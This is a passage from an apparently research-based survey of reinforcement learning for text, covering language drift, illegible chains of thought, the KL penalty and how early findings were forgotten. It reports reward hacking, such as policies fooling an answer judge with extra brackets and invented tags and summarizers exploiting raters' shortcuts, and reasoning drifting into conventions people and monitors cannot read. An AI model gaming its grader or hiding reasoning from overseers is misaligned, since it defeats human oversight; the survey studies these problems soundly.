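Without an addition, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". The message never mentioned a man, but the second agent still wrote the German word for "man". In one run, the pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

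This kind of drift differs from diversity collapse. The unconstrained agent used 3,197 different tokens on the captions, up from 2,867 before the game, but each message contained fewer different tokens because the agent repeated itself. It also used common words such as "the" less often, possibly because they helped the second agent less than nouns did.

The language-model reward restored much of the grammar, but it could not detect a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that should report two elephants and a lion but writes "democracy is a political system". The agent they trained made less dramatic errors, such as leaving out the colour of a jacket and adding stray quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from. Its messages were slightly more probable as English than those of the agent with both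 rewards, but further from the human translations.

Photographs helped to keep the meaning, but less than the paper's title might suggest. Adding the photograph reward to the language-model reward raised the English score by 1.1 to 2.0 points in four comparisons. Without any photographs, replacing the Wikipedia language model with one trained on captions raised it by 3.4 points, to 25.05. The photograph reward on its own did little for the English. Some of the caption model's benefit may be stylistic, since BLEU gives higher scores to messages whose wording matches the reference captions.

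### Fluent sentences with private meanings

Lee and colleagues compared messages with reference translations, which cannot reveal a private convention expressed in good English. Lazaridou and colleagues looked for such conventions by giving each speaker's messages both to people and to the listener that had trained with that speaker. They collected 400 human guesses per speaker and compared the results with the listener's. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses when the two scenes were similar.

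| Speaker | Its own listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| RL only, from a random start | 98 | 50 |
| Imitation of human captions only | 77 | 78 |
| Imitation, then RL | 82 | 62 |
| Imitation, then RL with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| RL chooses among captions from a frozen model | 83 | 86 |

The speaker that never learned English was the most successful with its own listener, but people did no better than guessing when they tried to understand it. Reinforcement learning after imitation made a speaker more successful with its listener but harder for people to understand. A KL penalty recovered less than half of the loss in human understanding.

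For the last speaker in the table, a captioning model wrote 20 candidate sentences, and RL trained only the part that chose between them. RL could not damage the grammar because it never changed the captioning model. This was the only speaker in the table that people understood better than the imitation-only speaker. The method needs at least one of the 20 sentences to be useful, and Lazaridou and colleagues expected it to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples might not fit the situation.

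A further experiment ruled out structural and semantic drift by letting the speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target. At first, the listener identified the target 88 percent of the time and people did so 92 percent of the time. When RL could also change how both agents processed the images, the listener's success rate rose to 96 percent, while people's fell to 88 percent. The captions were still correct English, but the speaker had begun to choose them according to conventions that only its listener shared.

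This is the hardest kind of drift to detect. "Mike has a hat" would pass both a grammar check and a comparison with the image. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the drift by the gap between the two listeners' scores, but this requires people to play the game, and it can miss a convention that doesn't lower the human players' scores.

### Seeded iterated learning

The additions that Lee and colleagues tried required a second language model or a set of photographs. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a remedy that needed neither. They borrowed the idea from research on how human languages evolve. Children learn a language from a limited number of examples, so regular patterns, which a learner can work out from a few cases, survive better than arbitrary ones. In the translation game, the method works as follows:

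1. Copy the current pair of agents, the students, to create a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game for 4,000 steps. Their German improves and their English begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher that writes English translate the French training sentences, always choosing its most likely word.
4. Train the English-writing student to imitate these translations for only 200 steps.
5. Freeze that student and train the German-writing student for 300 steps to understand it.
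6. Copy the students to make new teachers, and repeat.

The short imitation phase is meant to pass on what the teacher has learned about the task but not its newest oddities. The method is called "seeded" because each student continues from the previous one, in a chain that begins with a model trained on human language. In the usual experiments on language evolution, every learner starts from nothing, and the language can end up far from the original.

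Ordinary training on the game raised the German BLEU score from 15.68 to 27.11 but lowered the English score from 29.39 to 14.5. Lu and colleagues passed an approximate gradient from the second agent back to the first instead of using REINFORCE, so the drift does not depend on one RL algorithm. With seeded iterated learning, the German score reached 28.29 and the English score stayed at 29.4.

They also tested mixing game training with imitation of human translations, similar to the remedy in the negotiation study. With a low weight on imitation, English BLEU still fell to 19.16. With a high weight it rose to 30.84, but German reached only 24.64. A middle setting gave 29.73 for English and 27.35 for German, so the new method beat a well-tuned mixture by about one point of German BLEU.

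Two checks support the explanation. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's, so imitation filtered out some of the drift. When the researchers returned to ordinary training, even after 60,000 steps, the English deteriorated at once. The method therefore limits drift while it runs but does not remove the cause.

Grammar benefited more than meaning. A program that used the English messages to pick the right photograph out of 20 succeeded 21.7 percent of the time. That was about the same as before the game, and higher than the 9.7 percent after ordinary training. The agent still had trouble with rare words, and described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad".

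Twenty-two people also compared pairs of translations, and they preferred those from seeded iterated learning to those from ordinary training in more than 85 percent of cases. They preferred them to the pretrained agent's translations in 60 percent of cases when they could see the French original and in 41 percent when they could not. Neither of the last two results differs clearly from chance.

### Strange language in chains of thought

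A reasoning model is in a similar situation, although it has no partner. It writes a chain of thought and then reads it to produce an answer, and RLVR usually scores only the answer. Because the same network is both speaker and listener, training changes both roles together. Lewis and colleagues could freeze the listener, but that has no direct equivalent here.

Legible reasoning matters because people and monitoring programs check it for signs of misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that other methods cannot yet fully replace legible reasoning.

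*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an early report of odd reasoning. It described "poor readability and language mixing" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with RLVR that switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance. Mixing languages may have helped the model reason, but the drop in performance does not prove this, because any additional reward can pull training away from accuracy.

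Other cases are harder to read in any language. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (Jose, 2025) reports apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning by frontier models. Sullivan and Koller quote a fragment from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". They also give a milder example from Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge.

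When Jose removed the illegible passages, performance fell considerably. Sullivan and Koller conclude that such text is useful to the model and therefore legible to it. The result is stronger evidence that the text is useful than that the model can read it. Performance could fall even if the model couldn't read the passages, because extra tokens give it more computation before it answers, and removing passages leaves it with a text unlike those it trained on.

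### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller asked whether RLVR could produce drift by itself. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ KL( P_HL(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a question, P_HL is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and E is the average over questions. Nobody can calculate P_HL, but the proofs only require it to be fixed and to give every possible text a nonzero probability.

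Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that drift has no upper limit when training rewards correct final answers and has no other objective, such as a KL penalty. To prove this, they take, for each question, the reasoning that people would be least likely to write and attach the best answer to it. A model can move any amount of its probability to this combination without lowering its reward.

By the second theorem, supervised training on worked solutions does limit how far a model can drift from human language. This training penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the solutions in its data, and those solutions are a fixed distance from human language. The limit depends on the data and the starting model, and it can be very high if the data are unlike what people write. Both theorems describe how much drift an objective permits, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that in practice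 a supervised model may drift more than one trained with RLVR.

The third theorem leads to the paper's most worrying claim. Raising any cap on drift raises the maximum reward, so limiting drift always reduces the reward a policy can reach. The policy with the highest reward gives the best answer every time, but people sometimes give other answers. KL divergence is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something people write, so this policy lies beyond every cap. Mixing a little of it into any capped policy raises the reward, so the best policy under the cap must be at the limit.

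A model's drift from human language can grow even when its reasoning stays the same and remains just as readable. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 16, and people answer 16 in 90 percent of cases and 15 in the rest. A model writes exactly the reasoning that people write but answers 16 more often. If it answers 16 in 99 percent of cases, its drift is about 0.14 nats. At 99.9 percent the drift is 0.37, and at 99.9999 percent it is 1.06. The drift grows without limit as the model's probability of answering 16 approaches 100 percent.

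Sullivan and Koller grant that sharpening the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but argue that this is still language drift. Their example is a problem that most people get wrong. A model that keeps the human distribution of reasoning but nearly always gives the right answer must often write faulty reasoning followed by a correct answer. The reasoning would then no longer have its ordinary meaning, much like "Mike has a hat".

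This reply shows that keeping people's usual reasoning would be a poor way to solve hard problems. But a model can change its reasoning and remain readable. For example, it could write a correct proof in plain English that only one person in a million would have found. Under the definition, this proof drifts far from what people normally write, but a monitor could follow every line. The theorem does not distinguish such a proof from gibberish.

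The difficulty comes from the definition of drift, which measures how improbable human texts have become under the model. A model that always wrote the same flawless solution would have infinite drift, while one that wrote like a person half the time and produced gibberish the other half would have a drift of at most 0.69 nats. The third theorem therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion that better monitoring of reasoning must reduce performance. That conclusion may still be true of real models, which need their reasoning to find answers, but it would have to be tested by experiment. Sullivan and Koller plan to test the third theorem but have not yet done so. They also say that the drift needed for an acceptable reward may be small on some tasks.

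### An experiment with school mathematics

Their experiment tested a different idea, that drift occurs mainly when a model has to learn something new. If a pretrained model can already solve a problem, RLVR can just make the solution more frequent, as in the sharpening that Yue and colleagues described. Otherwise, training has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small pretrained models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times by imitation of the solutions. This table gives the share of problems solved:

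| Model | Before training | After RLVR | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemma | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The scores before training understate what the models could do, because the models tended to answer a question and then invent more questions, and the program graded only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right in another 41 percent of cases, so about two thirds of its improvement under RLVR could have come from learning to stop. For Llama and Gemma, the first answer was right in only another 6 and 2 percent of cases, so they had much more left to learn.

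Nobody can directly measure how far a text is from human language, so the researchers measured legibility. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length. Three other small models read the partial text, without the question, and guessed which answer the original model would give. A guess counted if it matched that model's answer, whether or not the answer was right.

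They then plotted the difference in legibility between RLVR and imitation at each cut and calculated the area under the curve. A negative number means the reasoning of the RLVR models was harder to follow. The area was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen. This fits the hypothesis, since only Qwen, which could mostly rely on existing abilities, showed no loss.

Llama and Gemma solved fewer problems after RLVR than after imitation, and confused reasoning is hard to follow even in ordinary English, so Sullivan and Koller also compared versions with similar accuracy. The differences remained, at −0.28 and −0.18. It is harder to rule out that the reader models had learned from worked solutions like those in GSM8K, which would make the imitation models' style easier for them to predict. The comparison between new and familiar tasks also rests on three models, and Qwen may differ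 from the other two in more than its initial skill.

In a further test, models read text from other runs of the same training method. RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma understood one another less well than imitation runs did, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model with the same training might not be a reliable monitor. Some of the difference in understanding is expected, because the imitation runs all copied the same solutions, while RLVR gave the models no common style to copy.

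The changes in wording were modest. In a problem about a dog groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30 percent discount, a Llama model trained with RLVR wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", then subtracted the discount and correctly gave the cost of grooming as $70. In another problem, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" to mean two fewer than 25. A person can still work out what both mean, unlike the fragments from GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their small models' writing did not become that illegible. GSM8K was the only dataset they found that all three models could learn by both methods.

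## The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model

The KL penalty lowers a policy's reward as the policy moves away from the pretrained model. Of the remedies in these early experiments, it has the clearest connection to current practice. It kept the cheerful chatbots' sentences plausible and helped people understand agents that had developed private conventions. In this line of work, the penalty was first applied to a melody generator. OpenAI began using it in 2019, and it became a standard part of RLHF. In 2025, some researchers training reasoning models dropped it.

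### Two imperfect guides

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) started with a network trained to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. The network was right 92 percent of the time, but its melodies wandered, and 63.3 percent of its notes belonged to an overlong run of the same note. Textbooks on composition have rules against such faults, and a program can turn those rules into a reward.

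Jaques and colleagues did not want to rely on the rules alone, because hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". Earlier systems, including MIXER and the chatbot by Li and colleagues, used imitation to give RL a workable starting point, and RL then overwrote what the network had learned. This does no harm if the reward covers everything that matters, but if it leaves something out, such as whether a melody sounds like a song, the policy can lose that quality without any drop in reward.

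They found a way to combine the two sources in KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a given policy, called the prior. Earlier algorithms of this kind had used simple priors, such as equal probabilities for all actions. Jaques and colleagues used a frozen copy of the trained network. Their objective is

L(q) = E_q[r(τ)] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

Here τ is a complete sequence, p is its probability under the frozen network, q is its probability under the policy, r is the reward, and E_q is the average over the policy's own sequences. A smaller constant c gives the reward more weight.

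One part of the KL term rewards sequences that are probable under the frozen network, and the other rewards high entropy in the policy. The penalty therefore discourages both strange output and loss of variety.

### The best policy under the penalty

A little algebra shows which policy maximizes this objective. Written out as a sum, it is

L(q) = Σ q(τ) [r(τ)/c − log(q(τ)/p(τ))]

Multiplying each prior probability by e^(r/c), and dividing by the total Z so that the results add up to 1, gives a new distribution:

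q*(τ) = p(τ) e^(r(τ)/c) / Z

In terms of q*, the objective becomes

L(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ q*)

Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q equals q*, so the best policy is q*. This policy can produce any text the pretrained model could, but with different probabilities.

Suppose a model can write only three texts, and the third is degenerate but gets a very high reward by mistake.

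| Text | Pretrained probability | Reward | Best policy, c = 4 | c = 2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.700 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.546 | 0.073 |
| Better | 0.299 | 2 | 0.351 | 0.384 | 0.085 |
| Degenerate | 0.001 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.843 |

At c = 2, the degenerate text gets about 7 percent of the probability. Halving c raises this to about 84 percent. Doubling c instead makes the degenerate text rare, but the better text then gains only about five percentage points over its original share. The penalty limits the effect of both mistaken and deserved rewards because it doesn't depend on whether a reward is correct.

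A text with probability p under the pretrained model becomes common once its reward exceeds that of ordinary texts by roughly c log(1/p). For the degenerate text, this threshold is 6.9 points at c = 1 and 13.8 at c = 2. Its actual advantage is 8 or 9 points, so it would become common at c = 1 but not at c = 2. The penalty therefore limits exploitation only while the reward's errors are small relative to c, although the errors can be larger on texts with very small p.

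### Melodies by the rules

Jaques and colleagues tried three algorithms with this kind of objective. In the Q-learning version, they added the log-probability under the frozen network to the reward but left out the entropy term. Ψ-learning and G-learning included both terms. They set c to 0.5 because they liked how the resulting melodies sounded, then generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

| Percentage of notes or melodies | Pretrained | Q | Ψ | G |
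|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in overlong repeats | 63.3 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 28.7 |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 37.1 |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 69.3 |

Excessive repetition, which carried a 100-point penalty each time, almost disappeared. The share of melodies with a single highest note fell, although such melodies earned a bonus. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the bonus being only 3 points. But at c = 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of such a melody by e^6, or about 400, so the trained policies were far from the best possible one. The bonus's timing may have mattered more, because it came at the end of the melody and training halved a reward's value with each step back to an earlier note.

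They also trained a policy on the rules alone, starting from the same pretrained network. After training, the frozen copy gave this policy's notes an average probability of about 0.026. That is one in 38, and the network had 38 possible actions, so the paper calls the policy essentially random from the data model's point of view. The policy was not necessarily playing at random, because a network with strong preferences would give truly random notes an even lower probability. But it had lost most of what it had learned from songs. Notes from the policies with a prior also became less probable under the frozen network, though they stayed above this level.

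In a listening study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people compared pairs of melodies and gave 192 ratings. They significantly preferred all three Sequence Tutor versions to the pretrained network, and the Q and Ψ versions to the G version. The study did not include the policy trained on rules alone, so it is evidence that RL with a prior works better than imitation, but not that the prior improved the music.

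### Molecules made of carbon

The same method did less well at designing drug-like molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, such as "CC(N)Cc1ccccc1" for amphetamine. A network trained on such strings wrote valid ones only about a third of the time. Jaques and colleagues rewarded validity, ease of synthesis and two measures of suitability as a drug. One of these measures, logP, describes how a substance divides between water and an oily liquid.

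The model learned to exploit this reward by writing "N" repeatedly or by writing a long carbon chain, "CCCCC", with an unrealistically high logP. The researchers then manually added penalties for strings that were shorter than any in the training data or had more consecutive carbon atoms.

After this repair, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3 to 35.8 percent and average logP doubled, but the other measure of suitability fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The model still mostly generated simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Jaques and colleagues explain that these tend to be valid and score well, and that carbon is very common in the data. A KL penalty offers little protection against such an exploit, because the pretrained model already assigns high probability to the components of these molecules.

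### The handover to OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to large pretrained language models. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a reward model that had learned from people's choices among four texts. They credited the KL penalty to Jaques and colleagues' papers of 2017 and 2019, and subtracted it from the reward:

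R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here π is the policy, ρ is the pretrained model, and β plays the same role as c. The paper gave three reasons for the penalty. It encouraged varied output, and it kept the policy within the range where the reward model was reliable. In the style tasks, it was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy trained on a sentiment score wrote incoherent text.

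Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β, raising it when the policy was beyond the target and lowering it when the policy was closer. They set the target at 10 nats for cheerful story continuations. At this distance, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the pretrained model. Trained with only 5,000 human choices, this policy beat the pretrained model in 88 percent of comparisons.

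The penalty did not stop the summarizers from copying. After they were trained on 60,000 choices, 98 percent of the sentences in their news summaries and 71 percent of those in their Reddit summaries were exact copies from the source text. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for Reddit. They liked summaries made by copying the first three sentences of the source even more.

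Copied sentences are usually true, which is an advantage of copying. The researchers found no errors in 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they also suspected that raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the model was exploiting the raters' shortcut. The penalty could hardly prevent copying, because the pretrained model already copied sometimes and copied sentences are fluent.

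The model copied much less when RL began from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Copies made up 30 percent of the sentences in its news summaries and 6 percent in its Reddit summaries. People still preferred the copying model in 74 percent of comparisons for news and 80 percent for Reddit.

One night, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have led to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it was trained to get the lowest possible rating. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The penalty had kept the text fluent, as intended, but it doesn't control what the text is optimized for.

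OpenAI kept the penalty when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a penalty at every token for moving away from a model trained to imitate human answers, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Even with the penalty, InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tasks, so the researchers also mixed ordinary pretraining into the RL stage.

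### Reward as evidence

The penalty was routine by 2022, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that its motivation was "not widely understood". They pointed out that the formula for the best policy has the form of Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior belief, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and their product, after rescaling, is the updated belief. On this view, training with the penalty approximates the updated belief.

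This gives a reason for the penalty even if the reward is perfect, because RL without the penalty would still favour a single highest-scoring text. It also distinguishes two kinds of failure: the target distribution can be wrong, or training can fail to reach it. The 84 percent in the example with three texts is a failure of the first kind, because the policy matches the target but a faulty reward has made the target wrong.

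Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that RL is the wrong framework for training language models. They wrote that RL without the penalty led to degenerate text, while methods that minimized a KL divergence without RL worked well. Reasoning models were later trained without the penalty, which weakens this argument, at least for mathematics, where one good answer is often enough.

The formula also has a practical use as the starting point for direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. As Lambert explains, DPO keeps the distance penalty as a fixed β.

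How well the penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can bring very large gains in actual usefulness. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are more common, some policies earn an enormous reward but are no more useful than the pretrained model.

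Suppose the reward overrates one text by a million points, and the pretrained model writes it once in a billion attempts. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 1,000 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the pretrained model is only about 0.013 nats. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with the safer case, so the concern is about future rewards.

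In ordinary RLHF, the penalty may have less effect than its popularity suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that it often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. The penalty lets a policy earn more proxy reward at that divergence, but no more true reward.

### The case for dropping it

Reasoning models gave researchers a new reason to drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training recipe that raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 50 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The recipe omits the penalty because a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary.

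The distance from the pretrained model adds up across tokens, so a policy that differs by just 0.01 nats per token differs by 100 nats over a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a whole continuation. A penalty strict enough to protect a reward model could therefore prevent a policy from learning to reason at length.

The reward had also changed, from a reward model to a program that compares the final answer with the answer key. Staying close to the pretrained model helps keep a reward model reliable, but the program works equally well on any text. DAPO rewrote its problems to have whole-number answers, which are easy for a program to read. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because the pretrained model no longer has to score every token.

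This is a reasonable case, but *DAPO* does not measure the effect of removing the penalty. It attributes the rise from 30 to 50 percent to five other changes. The researchers also saw gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, which they addressed by changing how they weighted tokens. *UloRL* followed *DAPO* in removing the penalty, while *Logic-RL* (2025), which also used rule-based rewards, kept it.

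### The case for keeping it

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, kept a very small penalty (β = 0.0001) during a long training run at NVIDIA. They argued that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that have not yet learned to reason. Their model had already learned from a stronger model to write coherent chains of thought, so it had an ability worth preserving. In their tests, the penalty slowed entropy collapse, as did two other methods.

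The penalty is too weak to hold back any text that earns more reward, because one point of reward multiplies a text's odds by e^10,000 in the formula for the best policy. It can still matter between texts that earn the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that the best policy leaves their relative odds unchanged from the pretrained model. If the pretrained model solves a problem in two ways, one three times as often as the other, the best policy keeps that ratio. With no penalty, the policy could abandon one method and still earn as much reward.

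The same property preserves exploits. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts and fools the checker in 2 percent. Even the best policy under a weak penalty will fool the checker in about 9 percent of attempts, because one in eleven of the pretrained model's accepted answers was a trick. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states more generally that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not the direction.

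Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty could dominate training and stop progress. When this happened, or when test scores fell, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Each replacement lets the policy move further from the pretrained model, which weakens the original protection. In the example with three texts, one round at c = 2 gives the degenerate text a probability of 7 percent. A second round at c = 2, starting from that result, raises it to 84 percent, the same as a single round at c = 1. The NVIDIA model developed a fault of this general kind, repeating its answers without stopping, and the researchers added a penalty by hand, as Jaques and colleagues had done for molecules.

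### Later comparisons

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training on school mathematics with and without the penalty. A program checked the answers in one set of runs, and a small language model that was given the correct answer judged them in the other. The table shows the percentage of test problems the trained models solved.

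| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the grader was a program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger one's. When the grader was a judge, the penalty prevented accuracy from collapsing from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. Policies trained without it had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Which side of the dispute the results support depends on how easily a policy can fool the grader. The models were small, and the researchers repeated only the runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

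Gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues' own method, did best in all four columns. Exploits often depend on exact formatting, so the method steers training away from places where a small change in the policy changes the reward sharply. It does not limit how far the policy can move from the pretrained model. They acknowledge that it could fail if a reward is wrong over a broad region.

Some of the penalty's poor results may come from its implementation. Programs can't sum over all possible texts, so they estimate the KL divergence from samples. One common estimate is correct on average, but its gradient, which training uses, is biased. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that versions with a correct gradient always outperformed this one when training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Comparisons of training with and without the penalty can therefore partly reflect a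 faulty implementation.

The penalty also matters more when nothing outside the model checks its answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained a model on mathematics by rewarding it for its own confidence. The strength of the penalty hardly affected the model's results in mathematics but strongly affected those in programming.

By 2026, several leading recipes had no penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and recent Kimi models as examples. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out.

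Lambert suggests that even without the penalty, RL tends to find solutions close to what a policy already does, because the policy learns from its own samples. This may be why reasoning models can do without the penalty but the melody generator could not. The melody generator's Q-learning algorithms also learned from stored older samples, and its rules carried penalties of 100 points.

Developers have since turned to the distance between the current policy and the version that generated its training data. An agent may take dozens of steps before it receives a reward, and by then training has often changed the policy that chose the first steps. Newer methods ignore tokens on which the two versions differ too much. This makes each update safer, but many small updates can still move the policy any distance from the pretrained model.

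## Which findings were forgotten and which were passed on

Developers who drop the KL penalty may have good reasons, or they may no longer know everything it was for. It is also unclear whether the other findings from 2015 to 2020 were forgotten. When researchers described similar problems in the 2020s, the field may have forgotten the early work, been building on it, or run into something new.

### Four tests for forgetting

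A finding consists of an observation and a cause. That RL made summaries unreadable is only an observation. The finding is that it did so because ROUGE gives credit for the right words even in broken sentences. A field has forgotten a finding if a later group's work passes four tests:

1. The later effect has the same mechanism as the early one.
2. No citation path leads from the later work back to the early one.
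3. The later group presents the effect as new.
4. The field pays for the knowledge twice, through experiments or a faulty product that the early result could have prevented.

A chain of citations connects almost any two papers on RL, so a chain shows that a finding was passed on only if each paper in it reports the finding. If a paper cites an early work only for its algorithm, its readers do not learn what that work found about loss of variety.

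A finding from the early period can have five kinds of history:

- Passed on with credit: later researchers cite the early work for the finding and build on it.
- Passed on as a default: they use the result but no longer mention its source or its purpose.
- Renamed: they know the effect under another name, which makes the early papers hard to find.
- Found again independently: all four tests are met, which is forgetting in the full sense.
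- New but similar: the later effect looks like the early one but has a different cause.

One finding can have several of these histories, for example if one group renames it and another then finds it again.

In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so widely accepted that people use it without mentioning, and eventually without knowing, where it came from. This does no harm in calculus, where few engineers cite Leibniz when they calculate a derivative, but people who don't know what a training method was for cannot tell when it is safe to leave out. Merton also warned against the opposite error, in which a historian takes any faint resemblance as proof that someone had the idea first, and the mechanism test guards against it.

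### What the later papers cite

Reference lists are the main evidence for the second test. The table covers six papers that shaped later discussion of these problems.

| Later paper | Early work on RL for text that it cites | Other origins it gives for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Ranzato, Wu, Paulus and Jaques, each with colleagues | None |
| Gao and colleagues (2022) | Nothing before Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Goodhart's law; reward hacking in games and simulations |
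| Kirk and colleagues (2023) | Jaques (2017), Ziegler and Stiennon, mainly for the training method | Three works from 2021 and 2022 |
| Sharma and colleagues (2023) | None | An essay from 2021 and experiments from 2022 |
| Shao and colleagues (2025) | Choshen and colleagues | Other evidence that RL brings out existing abilities |
| Sullivan and Koller (2026) | Lazaridou and colleagues | Agents that invented their own codes (2018) |

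Some of the missing citations mean little. Ziegler and colleagues don't cite Lee and colleagues' translation game, which came out in the same month as their own paper, or Choshen and colleagues' work on peakiness, which came out only about two months earlier. They also leave out the negotiating agents of 2017, but the main problem there was that two agents were adapting to each other, and a policy that trains against a reward model has no such second agent.

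A missing citation does not prove ignorance either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* connected reward hacking to Goodhart's law in 2016. The paper by Gao and colleagues makes the same connection without citing it, even though John Schulman co-wrote both papers and so obviously knew about the earlier one.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a missing citation should count. Let k be the probability that a group knew an early work, and c the probability that it would cite the work if it did. If the citation is missing, the probability that the group knew the work anyway is

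k(1 − c) / (1 − kc)

Suppose the probability k that researchers knew an earlier paper is 0.5. If they cite half of the relevant papers they know, the probability that they knew a paper they didn't cite is one third. If they cite nine in ten, it is about 9 percent. Nobody has measured the citation rate c for these papers, but it must be lower for an experiment with melodies or translation than for a direct predecessor. One missing citation is therefore weak evidence that researchers didn't know a paper. Its absence from several reference lists is stronger evidence that it was forgotten, though less so if the researchers copied references from one another.

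A citation doesn't prove that anyone used the finding. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, discusses the low entropy of RLHF models' output, but it cites Choshen and colleagues for a different claim, that RLHF training is unstable. The sentence with the citation doesn't mention peakiness, though a reader who followed the reference would learn about it.

### The tests applied to six findings

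| Finding | Same mechanism | Citation path | Presented as new | Paid for twice | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores for bad text | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Passed on with credit, and renamed |
| Pleasing the user | In part | None in the main later paper | In part | Probably, for testing | New but similar |
| Loss of variety | In part | For measures and methods only | Only for RLHF | In part | Closest to found again |
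| Gains without an informative reward | No | Yes | No | By the field | Passed on with credit, but new in its cause |
| Language drift | In part | Yes, to one early paper | No | In part | Passed on incompletely |
| Uses of the KL penalty | Yes | Yes | No | In part | Default whose reasons faded |

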